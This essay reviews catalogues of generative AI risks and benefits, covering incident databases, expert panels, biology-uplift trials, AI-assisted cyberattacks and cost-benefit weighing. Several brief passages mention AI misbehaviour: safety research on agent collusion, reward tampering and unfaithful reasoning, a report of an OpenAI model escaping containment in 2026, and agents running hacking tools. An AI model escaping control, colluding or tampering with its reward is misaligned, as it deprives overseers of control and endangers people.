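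Rao and colleagues think researchers also overlook malicious use. The evidence for that is weak, because malicious use makes up 17% of listed risks and 22% of incidents, and the language model's sorting could explain about three of those five points. The gap is larger for misinformation (6% against 13%), but a list needs to name a harm only once, however often it happens, so the share of a list given to misinformation is not a prediction of its share of incidents.

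### Mentions, incidents and severity

The ranking of research papers and the Delphi panel's ratings differ from the incident record for a similar reason.

| Source | What determines the order | Top entries |
|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff's review | How often papers mention a topic | Fairness; safety; harmful content; hallucinations; privacy |
| AI Incident Database, as sorted by Rao and colleagues | Number of reported incidents | Discrimination and toxicity; system failures; malicious use |
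| Delphi panel, severity | Average expected severity by 2030 | Dangerous capabilities; competitive dynamics; weapons and cyberattacks; concentration of power; false information |
| Delphi panel, top concerns | Share of experts who put the risk among their top three | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%); concentration of power (23.5%); disinformation and influence (22.1%); loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each) |

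Bias ranks first in the papers and in the incidents but is missing from both the panel's lists. These results can all be right. Suppose hiring tools wrongly reject 10,000 applicants in a year, at a cost of $2,000 each, and there is a 1% chance that year that criminals use AI to attack a power grid and do $50 billion of damage. In almost any year, an incident database would contain some of the rejections and no attack. Yet the expected loss is $20 million from the rejections and $500 million from the attack. Researchers might still publish more papers on the hiring tools, because those tools can be tested.

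The invented figures also show why neither number can replace the other. An employment tribunal that needs to know how many complaints to prepare for should look at the incidents. A government deciding whether to protect its power grid needs an estimate of severity, even a rough one, because it would learn little from a record with no attacks.

Some of the disagreement is only about labels. Hagendorff counts concentration of power and weapons under fairness and safety, so they seem to be missing from the top of his list. The sources come closest to agreeing on false information, which ranks high in the papers and the severity ratings and accounts for a good share of the incidents.

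The panel's estimates are least certain for risks with the fewest recorded incidents. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. The experts also disagreed more about risks with no historical rates to go by, such as dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, than about risks that have them, such as cybercrime.

### AI ethics and AI safety research

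Researchers are also divided among themselves. Those in AI ethics mostly study fairness, accountability and the harms of systems already in use, while those in AI safety mostly study how to keep capable systems reliable and under human control. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from research laboratories. One of the two researchers assigned each paper up to three detailed categories based on its title and abstract, and no second person coded the papers independently as a check.

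| | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Broad categories of risk | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards; misinformation; malicious use; human-computer interaction; automation, access and environmental harms | Noisy or unusual data; dangers in particular fields, such as driving; lack of monitoring; lack of control; unsafe exploration by AI agents; badly specified systems; attacks; changing conditions |
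| Concerns found almost only in this field | No way to challenge an automated decision; management by algorithm at work; data collection without consent | AI agents that repeatedly improve themselves; collusion between agents; tampering with the signals that reward an agent; written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer |

The ethics categories are the six areas of DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy, which Kasirzadeh helped write. Most of them are effects on people, while most of the safety categories are failures in a system. The same case can appear in both lists under different names. If a company trains a hiring tool mainly on men's applications and then uses it on everyone's, a safety researcher may call the problem a change in the data and an ethics researcher may call it discrimination. A compiler who merged the two lists could easily count the same problem twice.

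Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh highlight seven risks that both AI ethics and AI safety researchers study: systems nobody can explain, wrong assumptions about what a system should or can do, unreliable tests, weak governance, secrecy about training data, changes in data after training, and malicious use. The two groups often study them for different reasons. With models that anyone can download, for example, ethics researchers ask who is liable for the harm, while safety researchers ask how to prevent misuse.

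The two fields rarely discuss each other's positions. A language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns, and 95.4% of the papers scored low on both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal, which seems too strong, because a paper on how robots cope with faulty sensors may have no reason to mention fairness. The human check on the scores was not fully independent, because the researchers revised some of their judgements after reading the model's reasons.

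Of the other 163 papers, 32 mostly reject the other field's approach, and ethics papers do this more than four times as often as safety papers. Some argue that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems often lack, or that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harm. The objection about abilities has weakened as AI agents have become more capable, but the objection about distraction does not depend on how capable the systems are.

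Even so, outright disagreement about particular risks and remedies is rare. When a language model coded the positions taken in these 163 papers, 71% supported the risk or remedy under discussion, 26% accepted it with conditions, and only 1.4% disputed it. Nobody checked this coding independently. If it is roughly right, the two fields argue more about which risks deserve money and attention than about whether the risks exist.

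The wording of safety and ethics papers has become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the two fields' concerns may be converging, but they also point out that many researchers now write with the same AI tools.

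## How benefits are listed, and whether catalogues lean towards harm

AI ethics and AI safety researchers disagree about which harms deserve attention, but both groups write mostly about harms. Few catalogues list the benefits of generative AI, and those that do vary in how they list them.

### Where benefits appear

Stahl and Eke scored each issue for benefit as well as harm, though they had found little on benefits to build on. In their survey of the debate, they call the moral benefits of ChatGPT "somewhat fuzzy" compared with the more clearly defined concerns. The best-known concern was that students would hand in essays they had not written. The benefits commentators suggested included economic growth and "AI interns" that would give organisations cheap, non-expert help. Stahl and Eke accept growth as a moral benefit because it can improve many people's well-being, but a compiler can't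 tell from "growth" alone whose life improves or by how much.

Other compilers give benefits their own chapters. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) is a report of more than 200 pages from Stanford University about large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. One part describes what such models could do in healthcare, law and education, along with the obstacles. Another covers effects on society, such as unfairness, misuse and environmental damage. This format leaves room to explain each opportunity, but the entries have no scores, and readers have to match the benefits in one part with the risks in the other.

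Most catalogues list no benefits. DeepMind's researchers excluded them explicitly, and the editors of incident databases accept only harms, near harms and controversies. Official reports often have the same scope. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to make it safer. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations nominated advisers, but they were not asked for a comparable summary of the technology's benefits.

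### Why benefits are harder to list

Many benefits are small for each person but shared by many people. If a million office workers each save six minutes a week on their emails, they save 100,000 hours, about as much as 2,500 people work in a week, but none of them would report it to a newspaper. A fraudster who uses a cloned voice to empty one couple's savings account does less damage than those hours are worth, but an editor can log the case because it has victims, a date and a sum of money.

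Other benefits are things that did not happen. A patient whose tumour was found early with the help of AI cannot know whether the doctor would have found it anyway. Researchers can detect such benefits only by comparing groups of patients, whereas Avianca's lawyers could trace their client's trouble to specific court decisions that did not exist. Incident databases miss gradual harms for much the same reason, so they would be a poor source on benefits even if their editors accepted reports of them.

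Compilers also have reason to distrust reports of benefits, because many come from companies that sell AI. A company that advertises the hours its chatbot saves is unlikely to mention the hours its customers spend correcting it. But sellers often have the best data, so a compiler who ignores everything they publish will miss sound studies.

### Hagendorff's charge of negativity

Hagendorff argues that the literature on generative AI gives much more weight to harms than to benefits, and sometimes leaves benefits out. He attributes this to people's psychological tendency to attend to bad news and to deontological ethics, which is largely concerned with what people must not do. Someone checking whether a company has violated a duty does not need to count benefits. But a consequentialist who counts only the harms may reject a tool that would have helped more people than it hurt.

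The benefits he found were scattered across papers on different topics. Those on education mentioned personalised learning, those on art mentioned that image generators can speed up creative work, and those on jobs mentioned new occupations and relief from dull tasks.

He is probably right about the imbalance, but his study exaggerates it. Of his 29 keyword combinations, 12 contained "risk" and none contained "benefit" or "opportunity". He also excluded purely technical papers, so he could have left out even a good experiment showing that a tool saves time or improves a diagnosis. He does not report how many of the passages he coded describe benefits, so readers cannot tell how large the imbalance is, even among the 179 papers he read.

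Second, he argues that repeated citation inflates some risks, and he gives six examples. He cites studies with contrary findings for three of them, but for the other three he only asserts that the evidence is sparse or missing, which is roughly what he accuses other authors of doing.

| Claim in the literature | Hagendorff's reason for doubt | Did the doubt hold? |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people make pathogens | Experiments show no clear advantage over a search engine | In 2025, mostly; less clearly for newer models |
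| Models leak personal data | They are bad at connecting data with the right person | Only on a narrow definition of a leak |
| AI has a large carbon footprint | AI emits less than people doing the same task | For single tasks at most |
| Attackers use AI | Little evidence | No |
| AI manipulates people | Little evidence | Partly |
| AI destroys jobs | Little evidence | Still open |

### Pathogens

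The best test of the first doubt is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that could be useful in both medicine and the misuse of biology. About half could use the leading language models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

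This fits Hagendorff's view, but nine successes are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The people with AI also tended to get further before failing. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

AI made a much bigger difference to work on a computer than to work in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That number is a ratio of odds, which sounds larger than the change in accuracy itself, though accuracy still more than tripled, from about 5% to just over 17%. One explanation for the difference between computer and laboratory work is that text cannot teach manual skill.

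Another reason is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's conversations and notebooks and found that the models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Some participants who seemed to have failed for lack of practical skill had been following a wrong plan. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect. Hagendorff was right that the evidence in early 2024 could not support the claim, and the 2025 trial did not provide that support. But a company deciding how carefully to guard a model released in late 2026 should not rely on either finding.

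### Personal data and carbon emissions

Hagendorff's doubt about personal data rests on his narrow definition of a violation. Around 60 of the incidents that Rao and colleagues sorted involved private information that an AI system had leaked or inferred. Those cases cover every kind of AI and don't show that a chatbot had recited its training data, so they don't refute his narrow point. But that point matters less now that some models can search the web, because they can look up a person's telephone number without having memorised it.

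Total carbon emissions can rise even if an AI system emits less than a person doing the same task, because people do more of a task when it becomes cheaper. For example, someone who would never have hired an illustrator may generate 20 pictures for a birthday card.

Hagendorff accepts that training and running these models contributes significantly to carbon emissions. His comparison may be a reason to use AI for a task that somebody has to do anyway, but it does not justify leaving emissions out of a catalogue.

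### Cyberattacks

This doubt has proved wrong. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used AI agents to run hacking software originally designed to test defences. One such tool was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

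The details are less alarming than many earlier warnings. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, that their tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker lacked, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, but also easy to detect, at least for now. There is good evidence for a catalogue entry saying that AI makes ordinary attacks cheaper and more frequent, but still little for one saying that it invents new kinds of cyberattack.

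Three weeks earlier, Martin had written in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that technology companies were finding many more flaws in their software, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The two reports may be compatible, since attackers who use old weaknesses don't need the newly discovered ones. They also show that a statement about missing evidence can become outdated within weeks.

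Security companies are also tracking a rise in AI-assisted attacks, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), but they sell protection. A compiler who discounts a chatbot maker's claims about saved time should read security companies' warnings with the same caution. The NCSC is a more useful source here because it is a public agency and played down the novelty of the attacks.

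### Manipulation and job loss

Li and colleagues found many incidents of political manipulation or interference, so people do attempt it, but it is much less clear whether they change anyone's mind. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the International AI Safety Report found limited evidence that malicious actors use AI to manipulate people, or that internet users share such content widely. The same article mentions a study in which 77% of participants mistook text by ChatGPT for human writing.

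That last result also weakens the reassuring one, because if most readers cannot recognise generated text, investigators will miss some campaigns and the people persuaded by them will not report them. Hagendorff's doubt holds for the claim that AI manipulates the public on a large scale, but the lack of evidence does little to show that this harm is not happening.

Job loss is easier to count, but no easier to attribute to AI. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better than admitting to poor sales. Another may not replace the designers who leave, so no layoff occurs.

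According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the International AI Safety Report lists labour market disruption and shifts in demand for certain occupations as potential effects. The listing warns of these effects but does not measure them. Hagendorff was right to ask for evidence of mass unemployment, but the lack of it in early 2024 did not show that jobs were safe.

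He went further with threats from more advanced systems, such as AI that seeks power or evades shutdown. He called them "fictitious" and thought they distracted authors from present risks. The OpenAI model that broke out of its containment in July 2026 did not threaten humanity, but it makes "fictitious" a poor description of systems that escape human control.

### The same test for claimed benefits

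Claims about benefits can also spread through repetition, so they deserve the same scrutiny as claims about harms. A company might report that its system diagnoses simulated patients more accurately than doctors do, but a correct diagnosis helps a real patient only if the patient gives the system the right information, the hospital acts on the answer, and a treatment exists.

In the biology trials, novices with AI did far better on computer-based tasks but hardly better at the laboratory bench. A compiler who therefore refuses to treat a high score on a biology test as proof of danger should not treat a high score on simulated patients as proof of better health. Either score is a good reason to run a more realistic trial.

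In education, too, Hagendorff found in the literature both a hope that generative AI will personalise learning and a fear that it will make students lazy. Researchers can test either only by comparing students who have the tool with students who don't. Hong and colleagues point out that randomised trials in education, software development and political persuasion have often produced results that tests of the models alone would not suggest. A fair catalogue would list the hope and the fear together and give the evidence for each.

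Studies of productivity differ in their findings. *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) describes an experiment in which professionals did short writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Hagendorff cites this study beside his remark that benefits may be hard to observe, although Noy and Zhang observed a clear benefit.

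*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for software developers. Sixteen developers worked on projects they knew well, with AI allowed for some tasks and not for others. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is no guide to late 2026. The mistaken belief is more worrying for someone compiling a catalogue, because many claims about saved time rely on users' own estimates.

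Company profits don't reliably measure these gains either. If a translator finishes early and goes home, or competition forces a company to pass its savings on to customers, somebody benefits, but the company's accounts don't show it.

Much as with the harms, some claimed benefits are well supported for a particular task, but most of the broad ones are not. Hagendorff complains that authors seldom check their claims, but he does not mention that this is also true of enthusiasts.

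### The safety inspection

Compilers of harm lists can reply that their lists are one-sided on purpose. A lift inspector records a worn cable or a faulty door but not how the lift benefits tenants, and people don't regard that as negativity bias.

The reply works when someone has already decided to use the technology, or will also have other information when deciding. A law firm that has bought a chatbot for its staff needs to know that the tool invents precedents, and a paragraph on how quickly it drafts letters would not help prevent that. The International AI Safety Report can be defended in the same way. It makes no policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* explains. Governments can therefore combine its account of the risks with evidence about benefits from elsewhere.

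Listing only harms works less well when readers use the list to decide whether to have the technology at all. Suppose a legal advice centre is considering a chatbot for people who cannot afford a lawyer. If it read only about invented precedents, leaked case files and overreliance, it would probably say no. The list would not mention the tenants who would then face their landlords with no help. Lift inspectors can leave out benefits because everyone already knows what a lift is for. People don't yet know what a tool as new and general as a chatbot is for, so a list without benefits omits information they lack.

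Preventing a harm can also remove a benefit. A developer who stops a chatbot from discussing medicines, to prevent dangerous advice, also stops it from warning a parent that two common drugs should not be taken together. A developer working only from a list of harms would record this change as a pure improvement.

The comparison also doesn't excuse exaggeration. An inspector may leave out a lift's good points, but may not report a crack that isn't there or repeat one from earlier reports without checking. Hagendorff's charge of negativity has a good answer when a list is used to find faults, but his charge about citation chains applies to every list, whatever its purpose. Compilers can answer it only by checking the evidence for each entry and dating it.

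## Whether benefits and harms can be weighed in one balance

Even after a compiler has checked the evidence for every benefit and harm, a reader deciding whether to go ahead needs a way to compare the two lists. Stahl and Eke subtracted each issue's harm score from its benefit score to get a net score between −8 and +8. They did not add these net scores up into a verdict on ChatGPT, and they complain that researchers are seldom explicit about "the difficult process of comparing and balancing benefits and concerns".

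### What a net score leaves out

Very different situations can have the same net score, as three invented uses of a chatbot illustrate.

| Use | Benefit score | Harm score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting crossword clues | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Giving medical advice where there is no doctor | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0 |
| Drafting party invitations, and very rarely revealing a home address to a stalker | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0 |

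A regulator could ignore the crossword clues, but the medical advice deserves months of work because a good safeguard might remove much of the harm and keep most of the benefit. Sustainability seems to be a real example in Stahl and Eke's results. It appears among both their top benefits and their top harms, which would give it a net score of 0, the same as an issue that ChatGPT hardly affects.

Subtraction also assumes that a "high" benefit is as good as a "high" harm is bad. Stahl and Eke used the same labels for benefits and harms, but they had no way to check that the levels match. Whether a net score is positive or negative can also depend on how the levels are numbered. If the benefit is medium on both ratings and the harm is likely but minor, numbering the levels 1, 2 and 5 instead of 1, 2 and 3 changes the net score from +1 to −1.

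Compilers can avoid the first problem by publishing both scores next to the difference, as Stahl and Eke did in their spreadsheet. The second is harder to fix because it concerns whether different kinds of benefit and harm belong on one scale. Philosophers and economists have argued about this for decades, mostly in discussing cost-benefit analysis, which usually converts every effect into money.

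### The case for weighing

A hospital that rejects an AI translation tool because it makes mistakes leaves patients who arrive at night, when no interpreter is on duty, to manage without translation. The managers have traded one harm for another, whether or not they counted either. If they count both, other people can at least see the trade and object to it.

Weighing benefits and harms on one scale also helps people spend limited money well. Suppose a health ministry can spend $10 million on testing medical chatbots, which would prevent 20 deaths, or on testing diet apps, which would prevent two. If officials think that comparing the two disrespects human life and refuse to do it, they may fund the diet app tests, and 18 more people would die.

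The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that counting corrects common errors of judgement, since people tend to fear whatever they can easily picture. Someone who has just seen a celebrity deepfake may overrate that danger and overlook a badly designed benefits form that costs thousands of families money.

People can weigh benefits against harms without believing that only consequences matter. In *Defending Cost Benefit Analysis*, a reply to a critic, DeLong calls the method a pragmatic way to promote whatever values people hold. Matthew Adler and Eric Posner, also legal scholars, defend it as a procedure for finding out what would improve people's overall well-being, and accept that other things matter morally too. The economist Tyler Cowen describes a modest version that shows policymakers the trade-offs they face, such as how much efficiency they would give up for fairness. He finds this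 more reasonable than treating efficiency as the only value, but thinks it would do little to reform regulation, because regulation's problems come from poor incentives and information.

Some philosophers agree that the method is at least permissible. Railton (1990), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis As A Source Of Information About Welfare*, finds the idea neither morally outrageous nor conceptually absurd. Shrader-Frechette, in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, recommends it even to environmentalists, among its fiercest critics.

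Adding up benefits and harms is hard to reject when the totals only inform a decision, because the decision-maker can still choose on other grounds. The objections have more force against a rule that people should choose whatever has the highest total.

### When some people gain and others lose

When a patient accepts a painful operation for better health later, the same person bears the pain and enjoys the benefit. In a society, the pain and the benefit may go to different people. John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise total well-being, ignores the distinction between persons.

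Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. The economic gains to the whole population outweigh the total risk to health, so the factory is acceptable under a standard analysis. But the neighbours bear all the risk and get only a small share of the gains.

His second example is less convincing. A gas leak threatens a chemical plant. The managers can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second. Hansson thinks a rational person might still release the gas, to avoid being unfair to the repairman. About nine more expected deaths would be a lot to accept for fairness, and most people would probably want to know whether the repairman had volunteered.

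Li and colleagues found that most reported incidents harmed people other than the user, so the objection applies to much of generative AI. The hours that a marketing company saves with an image generator do not help a stranger whose face appears in a fake pornographic picture.

Defenders of weighing can reply that analysts may give extra weight to losses that fall on the worst-off. Suppose a tenant-screening program saves 1,000 landlords $500 each, or $500,000 in total, and costs 20 wrongly rejected applicants $10,000 each, or $200,000 in total. The net gain is $300,000, but it becomes a net loss of $100,000 if the analyst counts every dollar an applicant loses three times. Somebody has to defend that weighting as a moral judgement, and the same is true of counting every dollar equally.

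The other reply is that the landlords could compensate the 20 applicants in full and still be $300,000 better off. If they do, some people gain and nobody loses, which economists call a Pareto improvement. A policy passes the weaker Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. *The Missing Element of Environmental Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Coplan, 2018) treats compensation as the element missing from such analyses.

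Compensation also requires knowing who the victims are. Hansson describes three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a disease that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify all five victims. The second raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, so doctors know that it harmed about five of the patients but not which ones. The third raises the number of lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

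AI harms also vary in how easily they can be traced. Avianca's losses were easy to trace. A test of the tenant-screening program, however, might show that it rejects too many applicants from one district without showing which of them would otherwise have got a flat. If the effect were small enough, no test would detect it, and the landlords would not know whom to compensate.

### Acts that no benefit can justify

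Another objection is that some acts are wrong however much good they do. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a 1981 magazine article, Kelman imagines two friends on an Arctic expedition. One is dying and asks the other to return in ten years to light a candle on the spot. The friend promises but tells nobody, so breaking the promise would not weaken anyone's trust in promises. The journey would be inconvenient and benefit no one. On a simple count of costs and benefits, it would be wrong to go, and Kelman expects readers to find that absurd.

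He also describes police who frame an innocent man to deter thieves and are never found out. If the crimes they prevent would have caused more suffering than the man's imprisonment does, a utilitarian has to approve.

Kelman designed these examples to remove every side effect that normally makes broken promises and false convictions harmful. They are good evidence that morality involves more than adding up benefits and harms, but weaker evidence about regulation, because those side effects are usually present there. *Cost Benefit Analysis, Environmentalism, Rights*, an article in the *Cato Journal*, also argues that a critique of utilitarian philosophy is not by itself a critique of how regulators use cost-benefit analysis.

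Robert Nozick called rights "side constraints", meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal. The EU's AI Act contains rules of this kind. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer the emotions of pupils or employees, except for medical or safety reasons. A school therefore cannot defend such a system by showing that exam results improved.

The usual reply is to rule out forbidden options first and then weigh the rest. Kelman accepts most of this. He thinks that for ordinary decisions it is enough to know whether the benefits outweigh the costs, and that rights are not absolute, because they can conflict with one another and with the duty to do good. The AI Act also allows some weighing. It generally forbids police to use live face recognition in public places, but makes exceptions for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child, if the use is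 necessary and proportionate.

Limits are hardest to apply to risks. Nozick himself asked whether exposing someone to a slight probability of a harm that would violate their rights also violates their rights. If it does, nobody may drive a car through a town, and no company may release a chatbot, since any chatbot could defame somebody. If it doesn't, someone has to choose a probability below which the right no longer applies. Hansson, following Nozick, sees no way to derive that number from a theory of rights, because a theory that forbids stealing even a pin has no principle for ignoring small amounts.

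Rights are hard to include in the total because neither a finite nor an infinite weight works for violations. Oxford University Press' *Cost-benefit analysis* quotes Hansson's suggestion that analysts could assign negative weights to violations of duties. But if a violation counts as a loss of $1 million, a company can justify it with a gain of $1.1 million, which a side constraint should prevent. If the weight is infinite, any option that might violate a right has an infinite expected loss, however small the chance, so the analysis would treat all such options as equally unacceptable.

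### Values without a common measure

To combine benefits and harms in one total, analysts need prices for things that nobody buys or sells. Kelman describes how economists infer the value of quiet by comparing the prices of similar houses inside and outside flight paths. One problem is that people who live near airports tend to be those who mind noise least, or who work there, so their choices understate how much most people value quiet.

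If a company pays people $50 to record their speech for training a voice generator, those who accept are likely to be the people who care least about their voices or most need the money. The $50 is therefore a poor estimate of the harm other people would suffer if their voices were copied.

Kelman's second problem is circularity. People usually demand far more to give up something they already have a right to than they would pay to get it. An actor might pay at most $1,000 to stop a studio from cloning her voice, but refuse to sell permission for less than $100,000. An analyst deciding whether the actor should have a right to her voice must first choose between these figures, and that choice depends on whether the actor already has the right.

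The philosopher Jonathan Wolff calls cost-benefit analysis in its purest form a "consequentialism of money", and worries that officials use such a crude theory for questions ranging from airports to animal experiments. Scores from 1 to 9, like those of Stahl and Eke, avoid prices but still put social solidarity and the financial system on the same scale.

People can compare things without a common unit. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that creativity has no unit, but anyone can see that a great composer was more creative than a poor one. She also argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Suppose a library can afford either a chatbot that helps people apply for jobs or a weekly reading group for lonely residents, and the librarian cannot say that either is better. If they were exactly equal, a $10 discount on the chatbot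 should make it the better choice, but it probably wouldn't.

Net scores cannot show that two options are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not equal either. Two options with the same score count as equal, and one extra point for either ranks it higher. A compiler who thinks two options are on a par should say so in words and explain what each offers.

### Unknown probabilities and irreversible harm

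All of these calculations need probabilities. Hansson separates decisions under risk, where people know the probabilities, from decisions under uncertainty, where they don't. He thinks nearly all real decisions are made under uncertainty, even when experts supply exact figures, because experts are sometimes wrong. For someone relying on the experts in the Delphi study, the chance that most of them are wrong may matter more than any of their percentages.

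Multiplying probabilities by outcomes works best for events that happen often. If 300 people a year would die in traffic accidents with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, a government that makes them compulsory can be fairly sure of saving about 100 lives each year. The method is less reliable for a single decision. Hansson compares a 0.1% chance that 50 people die with a 10% chance that one person dies. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, but whoever picks the first option cannot know that fewer people will die, and there may be no later decisions over which luck evens out. Among the risks of AI, telephone fraud happens often, as traffic accidents do, while a permanent loss of human control would happen only once.

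Errors are more serious when they cause irreversible harm, because nobody can correct them afterwards. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, want compilers to include irreversibility in their ratings, arguing that it removes the possibility of repair or compensation. They sort 66 types of harm into 11 categories and rank the categories by how hard the damage is to undo, from environmental damage as the hardest to financial harm as the easiest. Oddly, they rank damage to infrastructure as harder to undo than injury and death, although infrastructure can be rebuilt.

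One comparison covers how 11 ethical theories treat reversibility. A utilitarian cares about it a great deal, because lasting damage adds up. Someone who judges acts by duties or rights cares much less, because a broken duty is wrong even if its effects can be undone. Raters who add points for irreversibility therefore favour some theories over others.

Khan and Prithula hope to avoid such favouritism by showing that the theories agree about what counts as harm. Their statistical test found a strong consensus on nine of the 11 categories and a moderate one on the other two. But this result followed from their own ratings. The test compared the average rating with zero, which stands for a neutral view, and they had rated no theory as neutral about any category.

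When probabilities are unknown and the harm may be permanent, one response is precaution, or acting before there is full proof. Hansson defends a version of this. He thinks scientists are right to demand strong evidence before accepting a claim, but that a decision-maker who ignores every early sign of danger acts irresponsibly.

Precaution alone does not determine whether to delay or go ahead, though. If a regulator delays a diagnostic tool for two years to study its errors, patients it would have saved die in the meantime, and their deaths are irreversible too. Precaution works best when little is lost by waiting, or when the worst result of going ahead is far worse than the worst result of waiting.

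### Hansson's test of fair exchange

Hansson starts from each person's right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks when somebody may override it. He tries five rules, each meant to fix a fault in the one before:

1. The risk is outweighed by a greater benefit to anyone. This allows the Swedish factory.
2. The risk is outweighed by a greater benefit to the person exposed. This would stop nearly all traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from most of the cars that pass.
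3. As in rule 2, or else several people share the same risk and the arrangement benefits the person exposed. Drivers may now endanger one another, because each of them gains from being allowed to drive.
4. The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. People can now exchange different risks. Someone may live near a factory whose product she never uses, while people elsewhere live near the factory that makes something she does use.
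5. As in rule 4, but the system must also be equitable. Without this condition, one class could do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than if it lived outside society.

Hansson proposes the fifth rule, which changes what someone who creates a risk has to prove. Under ordinary risk analysis, they need only show that the total benefits exceed the total risks. Under Hansson's rule, the company must justify exposing Ms Smith in particular.

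If a company trains an image generator on an illustrator's pictures, she might save a few hours a month by using it but lose half her commissions. The benefits to society may well outweigh the harms overall, but she would still be worse off. The exchange would be unfair even if she came out slightly ahead while the company made a fortune from her work.

The rule is hard to apply because Hansson does not say how large a "system" is. Almost any risk works to almost everyone's advantage if the system covers everything a modern economy provides, but very few do if it covers a single product. He calls the rule preliminary and accepts that it needs more detail.

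### Proportionality in human rights law

Courts face a similar problem when a government restricts a right for the public good. Many use a proportionality test with four questions. Does the measure have a legitimate aim? Can it help achieve that aim? Would a less restrictive measure work as well? If not, is the gain important enough to justify the restriction?

Suppose a government orders chatbot companies to scan all private conversations for plans of violence. Preventing violence is a legitimate aim, and scanning might help. But if investigators could find most of the same plans by getting a warrant to read a suspect's conversations, the order may fail at the third question, whether a less intrusive measure would work, before the judge has to weigh privacy against safety.

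This order of questions is the main advantage over a net score, because a measure that does nothing for its aim or is needlessly harsh fails before any weighing. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires every restriction to respect the essence of the right, which limits what the weighing can justify.

Judges answering the fourth question also lack a common unit for privacy and safety, but they must give reasons that a higher court can examine. Human rights law mainly binds governments, so a company releasing a product can borrow the questions but usually has no legal duty to answer them.

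### One case with numbers

An invented case shows how the methods differ. A company wants to release a voice-cloning tool in a country with one million adults.

- Each year, 10,000 people who are losing their speech would use it to keep talking in their own voices. Each values this at $500, which makes $5 million.
- Fraudsters would use it to imitate relatives on the telephone and cheat 100 people out of $20,000 each, or $2 million in total.
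- Ninety of the victims would come from the 100,000 people over 75.
- The company could require proof that the owner of a voice consents to the copy. This check would cost $400,000 a year, exclude 200 patients who can no longer give the proof, and prevent 80% of the frauds in every age group.

Releasing the tool without the check brings $5 million in benefits and $2 million in fraud losses, for a net benefit of $3 million. With the check, benefits fall to $4.9 million and fraud losses to $400,000, but the check itself costs $400,000, for a net benefit of $4.1 million. A simple cost-benefit analysis therefore favours the check.

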